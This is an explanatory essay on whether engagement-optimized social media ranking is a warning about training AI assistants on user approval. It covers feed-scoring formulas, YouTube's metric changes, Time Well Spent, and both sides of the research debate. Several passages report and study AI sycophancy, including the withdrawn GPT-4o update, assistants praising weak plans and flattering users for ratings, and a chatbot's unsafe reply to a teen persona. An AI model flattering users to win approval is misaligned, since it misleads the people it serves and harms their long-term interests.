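# What engagement-optimized social media did to its users, and what that suggests about AI trained for approval

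## How products are tuned to engagement and approval

Social media platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X use ranking algorithms to choose which posts or videos appear in each user's feed, and in what order. Since the early 2010s, the companies have tuned these algorithms largely for engagement, meaning measurable user activity such as clicks, comments, minutes watched and return visits. Many people think this left users worse off, though researchers disagree about how much harm there was and what caused it.

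Companies train AI assistants, general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly for approval. Approval is a user's or rater's favourable judgement of an output, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a preference between two answers. The companies collect people's opinions of the answers and train the models to produce more of what people liked. Engagement and approval are both proxies, measurable quantities that a company optimizes in place of the thing actually wanted.

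### Ranking a feed

Most people have more posts waiting than they will ever scroll through. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018) describes four elements Facebook used to choose among them: the inventory of available stories, signals that might bear on the choice, predictions about what the user will do, and a relevancy score for each story.

X, formerly Twitter, gives more detail in the description published with its code (X, 2026). The company explains that its system gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search across everyone else's posts. It removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that the user will take each of fifteen actions. Most are welcome, such as replying, reposting or lingering over the post. The unwelcome ones are pressing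 "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and ranks the posts by their totals. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so a post that seems likely to provoke them ranks lower.

Other large platforms use much the same template. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, a paper on giving users more control over recommendations, write it as

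score(u, i) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(u, i)

where u is the user, i is the item, fₖ is the k-th signal (usually the probability of some action) and wₖ is the weight on that signal. Some signals have nothing to do with the user, such as the likelihood that a post breaks the platform's rules.

The weights matter a great deal. In a hypothetical example, Post A is a friend's holiday photo, which the user has a 20% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to. Post B is a provocative political claim, which the user has a 5% chance of liking and a 4% chance of replying to.

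| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a like counts 1 and a reply 2 | Score if a like counts 0.5 and a reply 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (photograph) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Post B (political claim) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13 | 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225 |

The photograph ranks first under the first pair of weights and the political claim ranks first under the second, though the user and the posts are the same. With these probabilities, the order reverses when a reply counts for more than five likes. A negative weight can put the photograph back in first place. If "not interested" has a weight of -10, and the user has a 1% chance of pressing it on the political claim and a 0.1% chance on the photograph, the political claim scores 0.125 and the photograph 0.14.

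The first pair of weights is also invented, but the second is real. Hutchinson's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026) reported Business Insider's reading of the code X released in August 2026, in which a like was worth 0.5 points, a repost 1, a follow about 4, a reply about 5, and copying the post's link to share it about 20. These figures go out of date quickly. *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pointed out that when Twitter first published its formula in 2023, it kept the weights separate from the code because it adjusted them so often. By December 2026 a like was worth 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the releases by an X user called Mick.

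Companies usually choose weights by A/B test. They give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the ranking and compare what the groups do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest public account of this practice. It reports on a workshop of 18 people from industry and academia, with seven major platforms represented. It points out that "the platform maximizes engagement" can mean several things. At the lowest level, it describes the ranking formula, which uses predicted clicks and likes. One level up are the tests, typically a week or two long, that decide whether a change goes live. Teams also have targets over six to twelve months, which they check against users who never received the new features, and the company as a whole watches daily active users and revenue. A company can aim for long-term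 retention and still rank content by predicted clicks, because nobody has a settled method for working out which weights keep people coming back for years.

Real formulas are also more complicated than the equation, often with hundreds of extra terms. Most platforms give substantial weight to measures of quality, such as a score for clickbait or spam. But Cunningham and colleagues describe predicted engagement as the main ingredient on most large platforms. The commercial reason is clear, since users whom companies kept on roughly chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and returned less often.

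### From clicks to satisfaction

Platforms have changed the kind of engagement they aim at, partly because the early targets had obvious faults. YouTube has given the most detailed account of its own changes. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), a post on YouTube's official blog, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the system, recalled that in 2008 the site ranked videos by popularity on one "Trending" page. Personal recommendations followed, with clicks as a main signal. By 2011 the company had noticed that a click did not mean a person had watched the video. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan who looks for Wimbledon highlights, clicks on one promising thumbnail after another, and keeps finding somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. Clicks also affected what people made. YouTube conceded in a presentation, covered in Social Media Today's *YouTube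 provides new overview of how its video recommendation systems work*, that optimizing for clicks and views could reward sensational titles that drew people in without satisfying them.

In 2012 YouTube added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the loss because it reasoned that twenty minutes spent on a video was better evidence of its worth than a click. Watch time also had a flaw. Goodrow recalled staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Since few viewers answer surveys, engineers trained a model on the answers they had to predict how everyone else would answer. On its current help page for creators, YouTube describes its goal as maximizing "long-term viewer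 satisfaction".

These are a company's descriptions of its own motives, and they omit how much weight the surveys get relative to everything else. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. Predictions of the answers are rough; one platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions accounted for around 4% of the variation. People rating on a five-point scale also tend to answer 4 or 5 whatever the question, so one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

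So optimizing for approval predates AI. A platform that fits a model to people's star ratings, and then favours whatever the model predicts they will rate highly, is optimizing for approval as well as engagement.

### Training an assistant on ratings

Developers build an assistant by first training a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. At that stage the model can continue a document fluently, but it doesn't reliably answer questions well. Developers have several ways to improve its answers. The method that connects assistants to approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgements, rate highly.

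The work begins with comparisons. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Often this person is a paid rater following written guidelines, and sometimes it is a user of the product. People cannot read and judge the vast number of answers that training requires, so the developer uses the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number. In the standard version, the gap between two answers' numbers gives the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first:

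P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for the two answers. If they are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it until its predicted chances match people's actual choices as closely as possible.

The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring kinds of answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Without it, training tends to produce odd text that scores well but that people dislike, because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on.

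Some developers also train their models on ratings from the live product, where users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. OpenAI did so in its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too flattering. Ratings are one of several sources of training. Developers also reward code that passes tests and correct mathematical answers, and have other AI models judge outputs against written principles. Outsiders can seldom tell how much a given assistant's training depends on approval.

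Training an assistant on ratings resembles ranking a feed in its middle step, where a model learns to predict human reactions and its predictions guide what people get. But a ranking algorithm picks from posts that other people have written, whereas training on ratings changes what the assistant itself writes for every later user. Paid raters also don't face the consequences of the advice in the answers they prefer.

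### Engagement, approval and wellbeing

Engagement and approval are both supposed to indicate whether a product is good for people, so they are easy to confuse with wellbeing, which is how well a person's life is going. But what a person does, or says about a single video or answer, can fail to reflect their wellbeing.

Engagement and approval don't always match how much a product benefits its user. Goodrow's late-night viewer has engaged heavily and might give the videos four stars, but still be short of sleep the next day. Someone who asks an assistant how to dispute a bill and gets a correct answer in a minute has benefited with very little engagement, and would probably rate the answer highly. Another user might give a thumbs-up when the assistant praises a weak business plan, then lose money.

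The idea of revealed preference in economics, that choices show what people value, is a respectable basis for treating engagement as a sign of what people want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) describes engagement ranking as optimizing for revealed preference, which it contrasts with stated preference, what people say they want when asked. Platforms have noticed gaps between the two. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content" (quoted in Cunningham et al.).

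Approval is also an incomplete guide to what a platform should recommend. Goodrow acknowledged that a viewer might report being very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but said YouTube still would not want to recommend it. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, distinguishes between behaviour, preferences and longer-term values, and warns that treating them as interchangeable risks "conflating engagement with welfare". Lerman blames this confusion for rising polarization and poor mental health among young people, a much more contested claim than the distinction.

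Researchers mostly measure wellbeing by asking about it. A survey may have people rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, or report how often they have lately felt happy, anxious, depressed or lonely. The questions are about the person's life, whereas a star rating is about one item. Because different surveys use different scales, researchers usually convert results into standard deviations (SD), a standard deviation being the usual spread of scores between people:

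effect in SD = (average of one group − average of the other) / SD

Suppose researchers pay one group to stay off a platform for a month while another group keeps using it. Average life satisfaction ends at 7.12 in the first group and 7.00 in the second. If the standard deviation (SD) of scores in the population is 2 points, the effect is 0.12 / 2, or 0.06 SD. If scores also follow a bell curve, a gain of that size moves a person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. A gain of 0.2 SD would move them to the 58th, and 0.5 SD to the 69th.

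An effect of 0.06 SD is too small for most people to notice. A trial would need roughly 4,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that ranking changes typically have an even smaller effect on broad outcomes such as wellbeing, below 0.05 SD. But a small average can include larger effects on some people. The average would also be 0.06 SD if nine people in ten were unaffected and the tenth gained 0.6 SD, enough to move from the middle to about the 73rd percentile.

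Social media products have been tuned for engagement for years, and researchers have run large experiments to find out how this affects people's lives. Training AI assistants for approval is much newer. If engagement was a poor proxy for users' interests, is that any evidence about approval?

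## The case that social media is a warning about AI assistants

Some critics of social media now make much the same complaint about AI. They argue that platforms optimized for a measurable target that differed from what was good for users, and that companies training assistants on people's ratings are repeating the mistake. The argument predates chatbots, and its best-known advocate, the designer Tristan Harris, first made it about email and news feeds.

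### Time well spent

Harris used to run Apture, a startup whose software let people reading a website look up more about a subject. He wanted to help people learn. But publishers such as The Economist paid for the software because it kept readers on their sites longer, so Apture had to prove its worth by increasing that time. In *Making Technology Less Manipulative* (2017), a talk at Stanford, Harris recalled that he couldn't admit at the time that helping people learn and keeping them on a site had diverged.

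Google bought Apture and Harris joined the Gmail team. In 2013 he made a slide presentation called "A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention" and sent it to about ten colleagues. By the next morning 150 people had it open at once, and later that day 450 did. An executive then let Harris spend three years studying the ethics of design.

The psychologist Paul Marsden later published a transcript in *Google's Vision doc for digital wellbeing* (2018). Harris answered the objection that users make their own choices by arguing that products can exploit people's predictable weaknesses. One is the pull of variable rewards, which come unpredictably, as on a slot machine. People keep refreshing an inbox because, although they usually find nothing much, they occasionally find something wonderful. Endless feeds remove the pause in which a person might decide to stop. Notifications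 play on the fear of missing something and hide how much time they will take up. When you are notified that a friend has tagged you in a photo, you seem to be deciding only whether to look at it, but Harris thought you were really deciding whether to spend the next 20 minutes on Facebook.

Harris blamed competition more than bad intentions. A company that dropped these features on its own would lose people's time to rivals that kept them. He later called this the "race to the bottom of the brain stem", including in a PBS interview. He thought only a company that set the defaults for millions of people could stop it, for example by delivering notifications in batches. In the presentation, he argued from psychology and included no trial comparing people who used these features with people who didn't.

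The movement that grew out of it was called Time Well Spent. *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)*, an open letter from January 2018, traces the phrase to a 2013 conversation between its writer and Harris. By 2015 Harris was proposing a certificate for products, similar to an organic label, in *An ethical attention economy*, a talk at the research institute Data & Society. He left Google in 2016 to work on the campaign full time. The campaign became the Center for Humane Technology, which he co-founded with the designer Aza Raskin.

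The campaign's evidence on what users thought came from Moment, an iPhone app that tracks screen time. Quartz's *Your apps are making you miserable* explained that Moment asked people each week whether they were happy with the time they had spent on each app, then compared the minutes of those who said yes with those who said no. The Washington Times (2017) reported results from 200,000 users. About 99% were happy with ten minutes on Calm, a meditation app, while 77% were unhappy with an hour or more a day on Grindr, a dating app. GCN's *High Levels Of Unhappiness For Grindr Users Study Finds* reported that more than half were unhappy with Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. People happy with their time on Facebook averaged 22 minutes a day there, and those unhappy with it averaged 59.

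This is weak evidence of harm. People who install an app to track their screen time are probably already worried about it, and few of them answered. Thrive Global's *The apps that make us happiest* reports that about 20,000 people, 4% of Moment's users, gave ratings in an earlier round. Quartz also found no widely rated app, including Spotify, that people felt better about the more they used it, so the question may have picked up a general unease about phones. Still, the ratings support the narrower point the critics needed, that people can spend an hour a day on something and regret it, which a company will miss if it measures only time spent.

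A later survey, which Fortune covered, asked members of Generation Z which products they wished had never been invented. 43% of respondents said this about Snapchat, 37% about Facebook and 34% about Instagram, compared with 21% about the smartphone and 15% about YouTube. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt took the low figures to mean that young people don't much regret the internet's basic uses, and would regret less without algorithms built to hook them. YouTube doesn't fit this interpretation well, because it depends on personalized recommendations as much as the others do.

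### Facebook adopts the phrase

In mid-December 2017, Facebook's own researchers acknowledged that too much passive scrolling could be bad for people, according to Nieman Lab. On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company would rank posts from friends and family higher and show less from publishers and brands, according to Fortune's *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed 'More Meaningful'* (2018). Product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to encouraging "more meaningful social interactions". Zuckerberg wrote that research linked using social media to connect with people we care about to long-term happiness and health, while passively reading or watching "may not be as good", as quoted in Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook overhauls news feed to prioritise family and friends over brands*.

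Three weeks later he told investors that Facebook had already begun showing fewer viral videos "to make sure people's time is well spent". In the full statement, which Business Insider printed, he said the change had reduced use by 50 million hours a day. That was about 5% of all time on Facebook, according to Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after News Feed changes* (2018), or roughly two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. In May Google announced tools to help people limit their screen time, and Apple did the same in June.

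Critics saw this as close to a confession. More than four years after Harris's slides, the company with the best data on its users had conceded that some of the time they spent on Facebook did them little good. Still, Facebook gave up some engagement, which a company interested only in minutes would not have done. But Zuckerberg also promised that the change would make the business stronger in the long run, so the episode doesn't show what Facebook would have done if users' interests had permanently cost it money. Platforms can also count interactions, so Facebook had exchanged one kind of engagement for another, with effects on users that researchers still dispute.

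### The argument moves to AI

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, people inside AI companies called Harris and Raskin with concerns, as Harris recalled in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). That March, the pair gave a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma", in which they described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, because a ranking algorithm is an AI that predicts what will keep a person scrolling. They said engineers had given it a goal that sounded harmless, and the result was addiction, shorter attention spans, polarization and false news. By the time people understood this, children's friendships, journalism and elections all ran through the platforms, so the platforms were very hard to regulate. Harris and Raskin described chatbots as the second contact, and they wanted companies to slow public releases before society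 came to depend on chatbots too.

They expected the race for attention to become a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot had the closest relationship with its user. Raskin had tried Snapchat's new chatbot while posing as a 13-year-old about to go away with someone 18 years older. The chatbot replied enthusiastically, and when Raskin asked how to make a first sexual experience special, it suggested candles or music and added a reminder about safe sex. The speakers also imagined a system called AlphaPersuade, modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had become superhuman at the board game Go by playing against itself. AlphaPersuade would practise persuasion the same way, with two chatbots each trying to get the other to say nice things about a secret topic.

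The talk reached many people, but it treated the harms of social media as settled, and one staged conversation shows only that a safeguard was missing. The race to intimacy is the part of the talk that is relevant to training AI for approval. Most of the dangers the talk listed, such as voice-cloning scams and automated hacking, come from what AI can do and would exist however developers trained their assistants. Harris even said that the new systems were "not even optimizing for anything particularly".

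The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put more weight on business models in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI* (2024), an essay for MIT Technology Review. They named five features of social media that had harmed society and that AI shares: advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolization. Advertising led platforms to put engagement first and collect personal data to target ads. Companies that offer assistants have an even better excuse to collect data, because an assistant needs a lot of personal information to be useful. People will tend to treat it as a friend, and may not be able to tell whether it recommends a toaster because the toaster is good or because the manufacturer paid. Leaving will also be hard. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, and they may stay with an assistant because no other has as much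 information about them. These concerns would apply even to an assistant that was never trained on user approval.

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Her essay for The New York Times, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, is mostly about how companies gradually abandon their promises. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, which require clear labels and forbid any influence on answers, but she doubted that later ones would. Facebook had once promised users control of their data and a vote on its policies. It later abolished the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig added that OpenAI was reportedly already optimizing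 for daily active users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. Although she had worked at OpenAI, she was citing press reports here and drawing an inference from them.

Two 2026 papers attribute the problem to the training itself. One of them, *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google's own research divisions. It defines "alignment myopia" as a narrow focus on what people prefer at the moment, with too little attention to what follows. People rate an answer just after reading it, when they have already had benefits such as relief, saved effort or a feeling of competence, but the costs may take months to appear. A student who has an assistant write an essay gets a good essay at once and finds out much later that they can't write one. A lonely person gets comfort tonight but may have less patience with friends next year. Ratings collected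 tonight don't reflect either cost, so a reward model fitted to them can't learn to avoid it.

Denton and colleagues also draw a less familiar lesson from social media. When platforms saw that clicks were a poor guide, many began optimizing for "long-term value", but they mostly defined it as whether users kept coming back. People also keep coming back to things that are bad for them, so looking further ahead is not enough if the company is still measuring use. Denton and colleagues review other people's studies and report no new experiment, and they note that training is only one cause of the risks they describe.

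Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, explain why developers can't easily correct this. Suppose someone asks an assistant every week whether a romantic interest who seldom replies still likes them. "They're probably just busy" is a kind and plausible answer each time, and most raters would prefer it to a blunter one. Repeated for months, it helps the person avoid facing the facts. To train against this, a developer would have to learn how things turned out and then work out which of dozens of answers caused the harm, a difficulty machine-learning researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Ratings of single answers are plentiful and easy to collect, so developers train on those.

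Anderson and colleagues think immediate preference is a reasonable target for coding or summarizing, where the user can soon tell whether the answer worked, but a bad one for advice about relationships and hard decisions. They want developers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term wellbeing. They accept that following up on people's lives raises privacy problems, and that an assistant which pushes back can be paternalistic.

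This is the most persuasive version of the case because it doesn't depend on advertisements or a cynical company. It also depends least on social media, since the gap between how a user rates an answer today and how that answer affects their life a year later would exist even if nobody had ever built a news feed. The history of social media adds a reason to doubt that companies will close the gap unprompted.

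### The premises

Put together, the argument from precedent runs like this:

1. Social media companies optimized a measurable proxy, engagement.
2. Engagement diverged from users' good, and optimizing it left many of them worse off.
3. The companies were slow to notice this, or noticed and were slow to act.
4. Developers train assistants on a similar proxy, approval.
5. Assistants are more persuasive and more personal than feeds, so a similar divergence could do more damage.

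The conclusion is that assistants tuned for approval will probably leave many users worse off too, and that their makers will be slow to fix the problem. This is an argument by analogy, so all five premises could be true and the conclusion still false.

All five are at least partly empirical. Hardly anyone disputes that platforms optimized for engagement, since the companies have described doing it. The claim that this hurt users combines two claims that researchers can test separately: that using the platforms made people unhappy, and that the ranking was responsible. Deactivation experiments, which pay some people to stop using a platform, can test the first but not the second, because people might be just as unhappy with a chronological feed. To test the second, researchers have to keep people on the platform and change the algorithm.

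The public record is mixed on whether companies were slow to change. YouTube moved away from clicks in 2012, a year before Harris made his slides, but Facebook didn't announce its change of goal until 2018. Internal documents would be the best evidence for historians studying the question.

Developers are known to train AI assistants on approval, but how closely approval resembles engagement is partly a matter of judgement. Experiments can at least show whether people give high ratings to answers that serve them badly, and trials that follow users for weeks can show whether they end up worse off. Researchers can also measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation. But a persuasive assistant could talk someone into going to bed as easily as into staying up to chat, so its effect on users depends on what its developers reward.

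## The case that the warning is overdrawn

People who think the warning is overdrawn give two reasons. Some researchers doubt that social media did much harm. Other writers accept that it did some harm but blame it on features that AI assistants don't have.

### Doubts about the harm

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has studied adolescents' mental health for 25 years. In a Nature review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, quoted in Platformer's *Why social media bans are gaining steam*, she wrote that its claim of a technology-driven epidemic of mental illness "is not supported by science". In a TED talk in April 2026, she said that using social media "does not show up in our longitudinal studies as a major cause" of teenagers' symptoms, according to UC Irvine's *Stop blaming the phone*. In her studies, which follow the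 same young people for years, depressed girls use social media more, but using it more doesn't seem to predict depression later. Odgers thinks the adults in children's lives matter more. She calls caregivers' mental health by far the strongest predictor of children's, and points out that 1.2 million American children lost a parent to drugs or firearms between 1999 and 2020.

Platformer accepted that the data are mixed and the effects small, but objected that the talk left out the direct harms that social networks are often complicit in. If those harms are severe but rare, they will barely change an average.

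The psychologist Christopher Ferguson goes further than Odgers. After reviewing experiments in which people cut back on social media, he concluded that "mean effect sizes are no different from zero". The quotation comes from a critique of the review, Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, which argues that the review had an invalid design and erroneous data. Ferguson, Kaye and colleagues, in *There Is No Evidence That Time Spent on Social Media Is Correlated*, also pooled 46 studies of young people and found no evidence that heavier users had worse mental health. But time spent is a crude measure, because it counts an hour of messaging friends the same as an hour of watching whatever the algorithm picks.

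Andrew Przybylski, a psychologist at Oxford, puts more stress on how weak the evidence is. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared what three American bodies published on social media and adolescents in 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access further. The National Academies found that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The American Psychological Association concluded that using social media was neither inherently good nor inherently bad for young people. Between them, the three bodies cited 617 different academic papers, with less than 1% overlap. The paper is about how officials summarize research, so it doesn't show what social media does to anyone. But it is a good reason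 not to settle the question by citing an official report, and its warning against "premature certainty" also applies to confident denials of harm.

Ferguson thinks the average effect is about zero, and Odgers thinks social media is not a major cause of teenagers' problems. Przybylski's position is more compatible with serious harm, because an effect that nobody has measured properly could still be large.

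Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, thinks most users are fine and a few are in real trouble. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), an article prompted by court verdicts against Meta and YouTube, she says "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who can't stop even though their use seriously impairs their lives, and the wrong word for the vast majority. She adds that applying the label to everybody makes it harder to hold platforms responsible for the people they do hurt.

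In one experiment, people who left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks reported feeling very slightly better. Discussing the result in the Marginal Revolution post *Is this a lot or a little?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked what was wrong with a simple model in which the platforms help people stay in touch and express their opinions "at the cost of only a very modest annoyance". Questions about mood would pick up the annoyance but could easily miss the benefits. Economists also point out that many users would demand a large payment to give these services up, which is odd if they would be better off without them.

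### A history of panics

Many people believe social media is harmful despite such thin evidence, and Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, has offered an explanation that doesn't depend on social media. Her paper *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who studied hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. In 1941, Preston reported that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The heavy listeners and viewers were more nervous, slept worse and were in poorer general health. Many parents today would be happy for their children to listen to radio plays, but parents in 1941 had had little time to get used to radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940.

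Eighteenth-century critics had worried about addiction to novels in much the same way, and later ones worried about comics and television. Orben describes a cycle with four stages:

1. A new technology spreads, and people begin to worry about what it is doing to the young.
2. Politicians take up the worry, sometimes for their own gain, and leave it to scientists to find a solution.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology.
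4. Their results come too late to guide policy, and by then people are worrying about something newer.

Mansfield, Przybylski and others applied this history to AI in a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*. They list television, home video games, online games, social media and smartphones as successive objects of concern, with AI next. The technology-policy think tank ITIF uses the pattern in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) to argue against regulating chatbots with the age checks and outright bans that some legislators have applied to social media.

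The panic argument shows that public alarm is poor evidence of harm, since people have been alarmed by almost every new medium, but not that any particular alarm is mistaken. People stopped worrying about radio as newer things came along, not because researchers had found it harmless. Radio also lacked the feature of modern feeds that matters most to critics such as Tristan Harris. Every household heard the same episode, and the station couldn't adjust it to whatever kept a particular child listening.

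Orben and Przybylski don't use the argument to dismiss concern about AI. According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University complained in *Science* that research moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. Przybylski wants researchers and companies to collaborate on AI early, because otherwise "in ten years we could be back to square one", as The Sector's *Oxford researchers outline recommendations for AI and young people* reported.

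### A different kind of product

Other writers accept that social media hurt people but deny that assistants will hurt them in the same way. Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, makes this case most clearly in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That* (2026). He observes that child-safety policy has focused for thirty years on who is talking to the child. Social media connects people, so parents worry about what another person might do through it. A general-purpose assistant has nobody at the other end, and children mostly use it for schoolwork and looking things up. It has no classmates to exclude them, no strangers with bad intentions, no feed of other people's holidays and no public count of likes.

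Hinduja makes an exception for companions, chatbots built mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. But Hinduja's own evidence shows that companions are hard to separate from assistants. In Hinduja and Justin Patchin's national survey, 60% of teenagers who used conversational AI turned to it for friendship, and nearly half reported at least one harmful experience, such as manipulation or pressure to reveal secrets. Hinduja also discusses Adam Raine, a teenager whose death has become the most widely cited in the debate. Raine reportedly began by asking ChatGPT about homework and over some months came to confide in it. Hinduja concludes that the same shift can happen with any assistant, and that laws should address how a system behaves deep into a conversation instead of what category it belongs to. So although the absence of other people rules out bullying by classmates, a user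 can still become too attached to the assistant, as Harris and Raskin feared when they predicted a "race to intimacy".

Szczesny argues in *LLMs Are Not Like Social Media* that social media, where people perform for an audience, amplifies their feelings about others, while a private conversation with a chatbot amplifies their feelings about themselves. Szczesny doesn't find this difference especially comforting and leaves open whether the overall effect will be similar.

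Two writers think AI may even repair some of the damage social media did, though they have public debate in mind more than users' happiness. In *Pro-social media*, written in early 2026, the journalist Dylan Matthews pointed out that a feed gives each person a different selection, whereas an assistant with no information about the user answers everyone in roughly the same way. He therefore expects assistants to bring people's views of reality closer together. The philosopher Dan Williams built on this in an essay that March, calling language models "not a continuation of social media, but a powerful corrective to it", as quoted by Hvylya. Williams also called the thesis "highly speculative". Matthews's main doubt is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. He suspects that the worst cases involve a minority of users and arise after the model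 has taken in a great deal of context, which an assistant that remembers months of conversation would have.

A fuller version of the argument would hold that social comparison and peer pressure caused most of the unhappiness, so assistants, which involve neither, should not harm their users' wellbeing. No one clearly defends this view, since Hinduja writes about child-safety law and Matthews and Williams about public opinion. Cowen disputes its premise in *A simple model of AI and social media* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), arguing that many teenagers scroll because the feed is fun and informative, and that the problem would be fairly easy to solve if it were mainly one of social pressure. If Cowen is right, an assistant could still draw people in without peers, because a product can be fun with no one else on it.

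Tappin points out in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that how much harm a chatbot does depends on what its users would have done otherwise, which applies to every comparison of this kind. Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot about a quarrel may ask a close friend, and Tappin thinks the friend might well be more flattering.

### Tasks that users can judge

People often open a feed with nothing particular in mind. They are more likely to bring an assistant a task, such as fixing a spreadsheet or translating a letter, and can see whether the assistant did it. A favourable rating of a working spreadsheet is much better evidence that the user benefited than a click on a video.

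Nobody seems to have developed this argument at length. Eric Levitz comes closest in Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026), where he argues that AI companies have paying customers who need accuracy. A social media company can profit from a flat-Earth video as easily as from a lecture on astrophysics, but a law firm won't pay for an AI that gets case law wrong, however entertaining its answers are. Levitz thinks ordinary users benefit too, because it is hard to make a model indulge their prejudices without also making it worse at professional work.

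Critics of approval training accept part of this, as Anderson and colleagues do for coding and summarizing. But people use assistants for much more than that. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use involved asking for something other than a piece of writing or a finished task. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they often can't judge the reply well. A lawyer can look up a citation, but someone who asks whether to leave a marriage has nothing to check the advice against. Vox also warns that sycophancy could get dramatically worse if an AI company that was losing business customers decided to rely on consumer engagement for revenue.

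### A better metric

A company that trains a model has to measure something, so telling it to distrust metrics doesn't help much. On this view, social media companies went wrong by choosing a bad metric and keeping it too long, and AI companies can choose a better one.

OpenAI has made this case for itself. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". After withdrawing its overly agreeable model that April, it promised to get better at measuring long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximize people's time because the product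 was free and those who liked it subscribed.

OpenAI has an obvious interest in being believed. In the same post, it says it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign of usefulness. Denton and colleagues criticized platforms for relying on this same measure. Turley's reason also became somewhat less convincing six months later, when OpenAI began testing advertisements.

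The essayist Dan Shipper, whose company Every sells AI tools, thinks AI already has a better signal of what users want than social media did. In *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin*, Shipper (2025) compares social media to a diner where you order an omelette and the waiter brings cake because he saw you looking at it. Feeds could only use people's clicks, whereas an assistant can respond to a request such as "Help me stop doom-scrolling". This is a real advantage, but the ratings used in training reward whichever answer people liked best, and someone might ask for honest criticism of a novel and then give the thumbs-up to praise.

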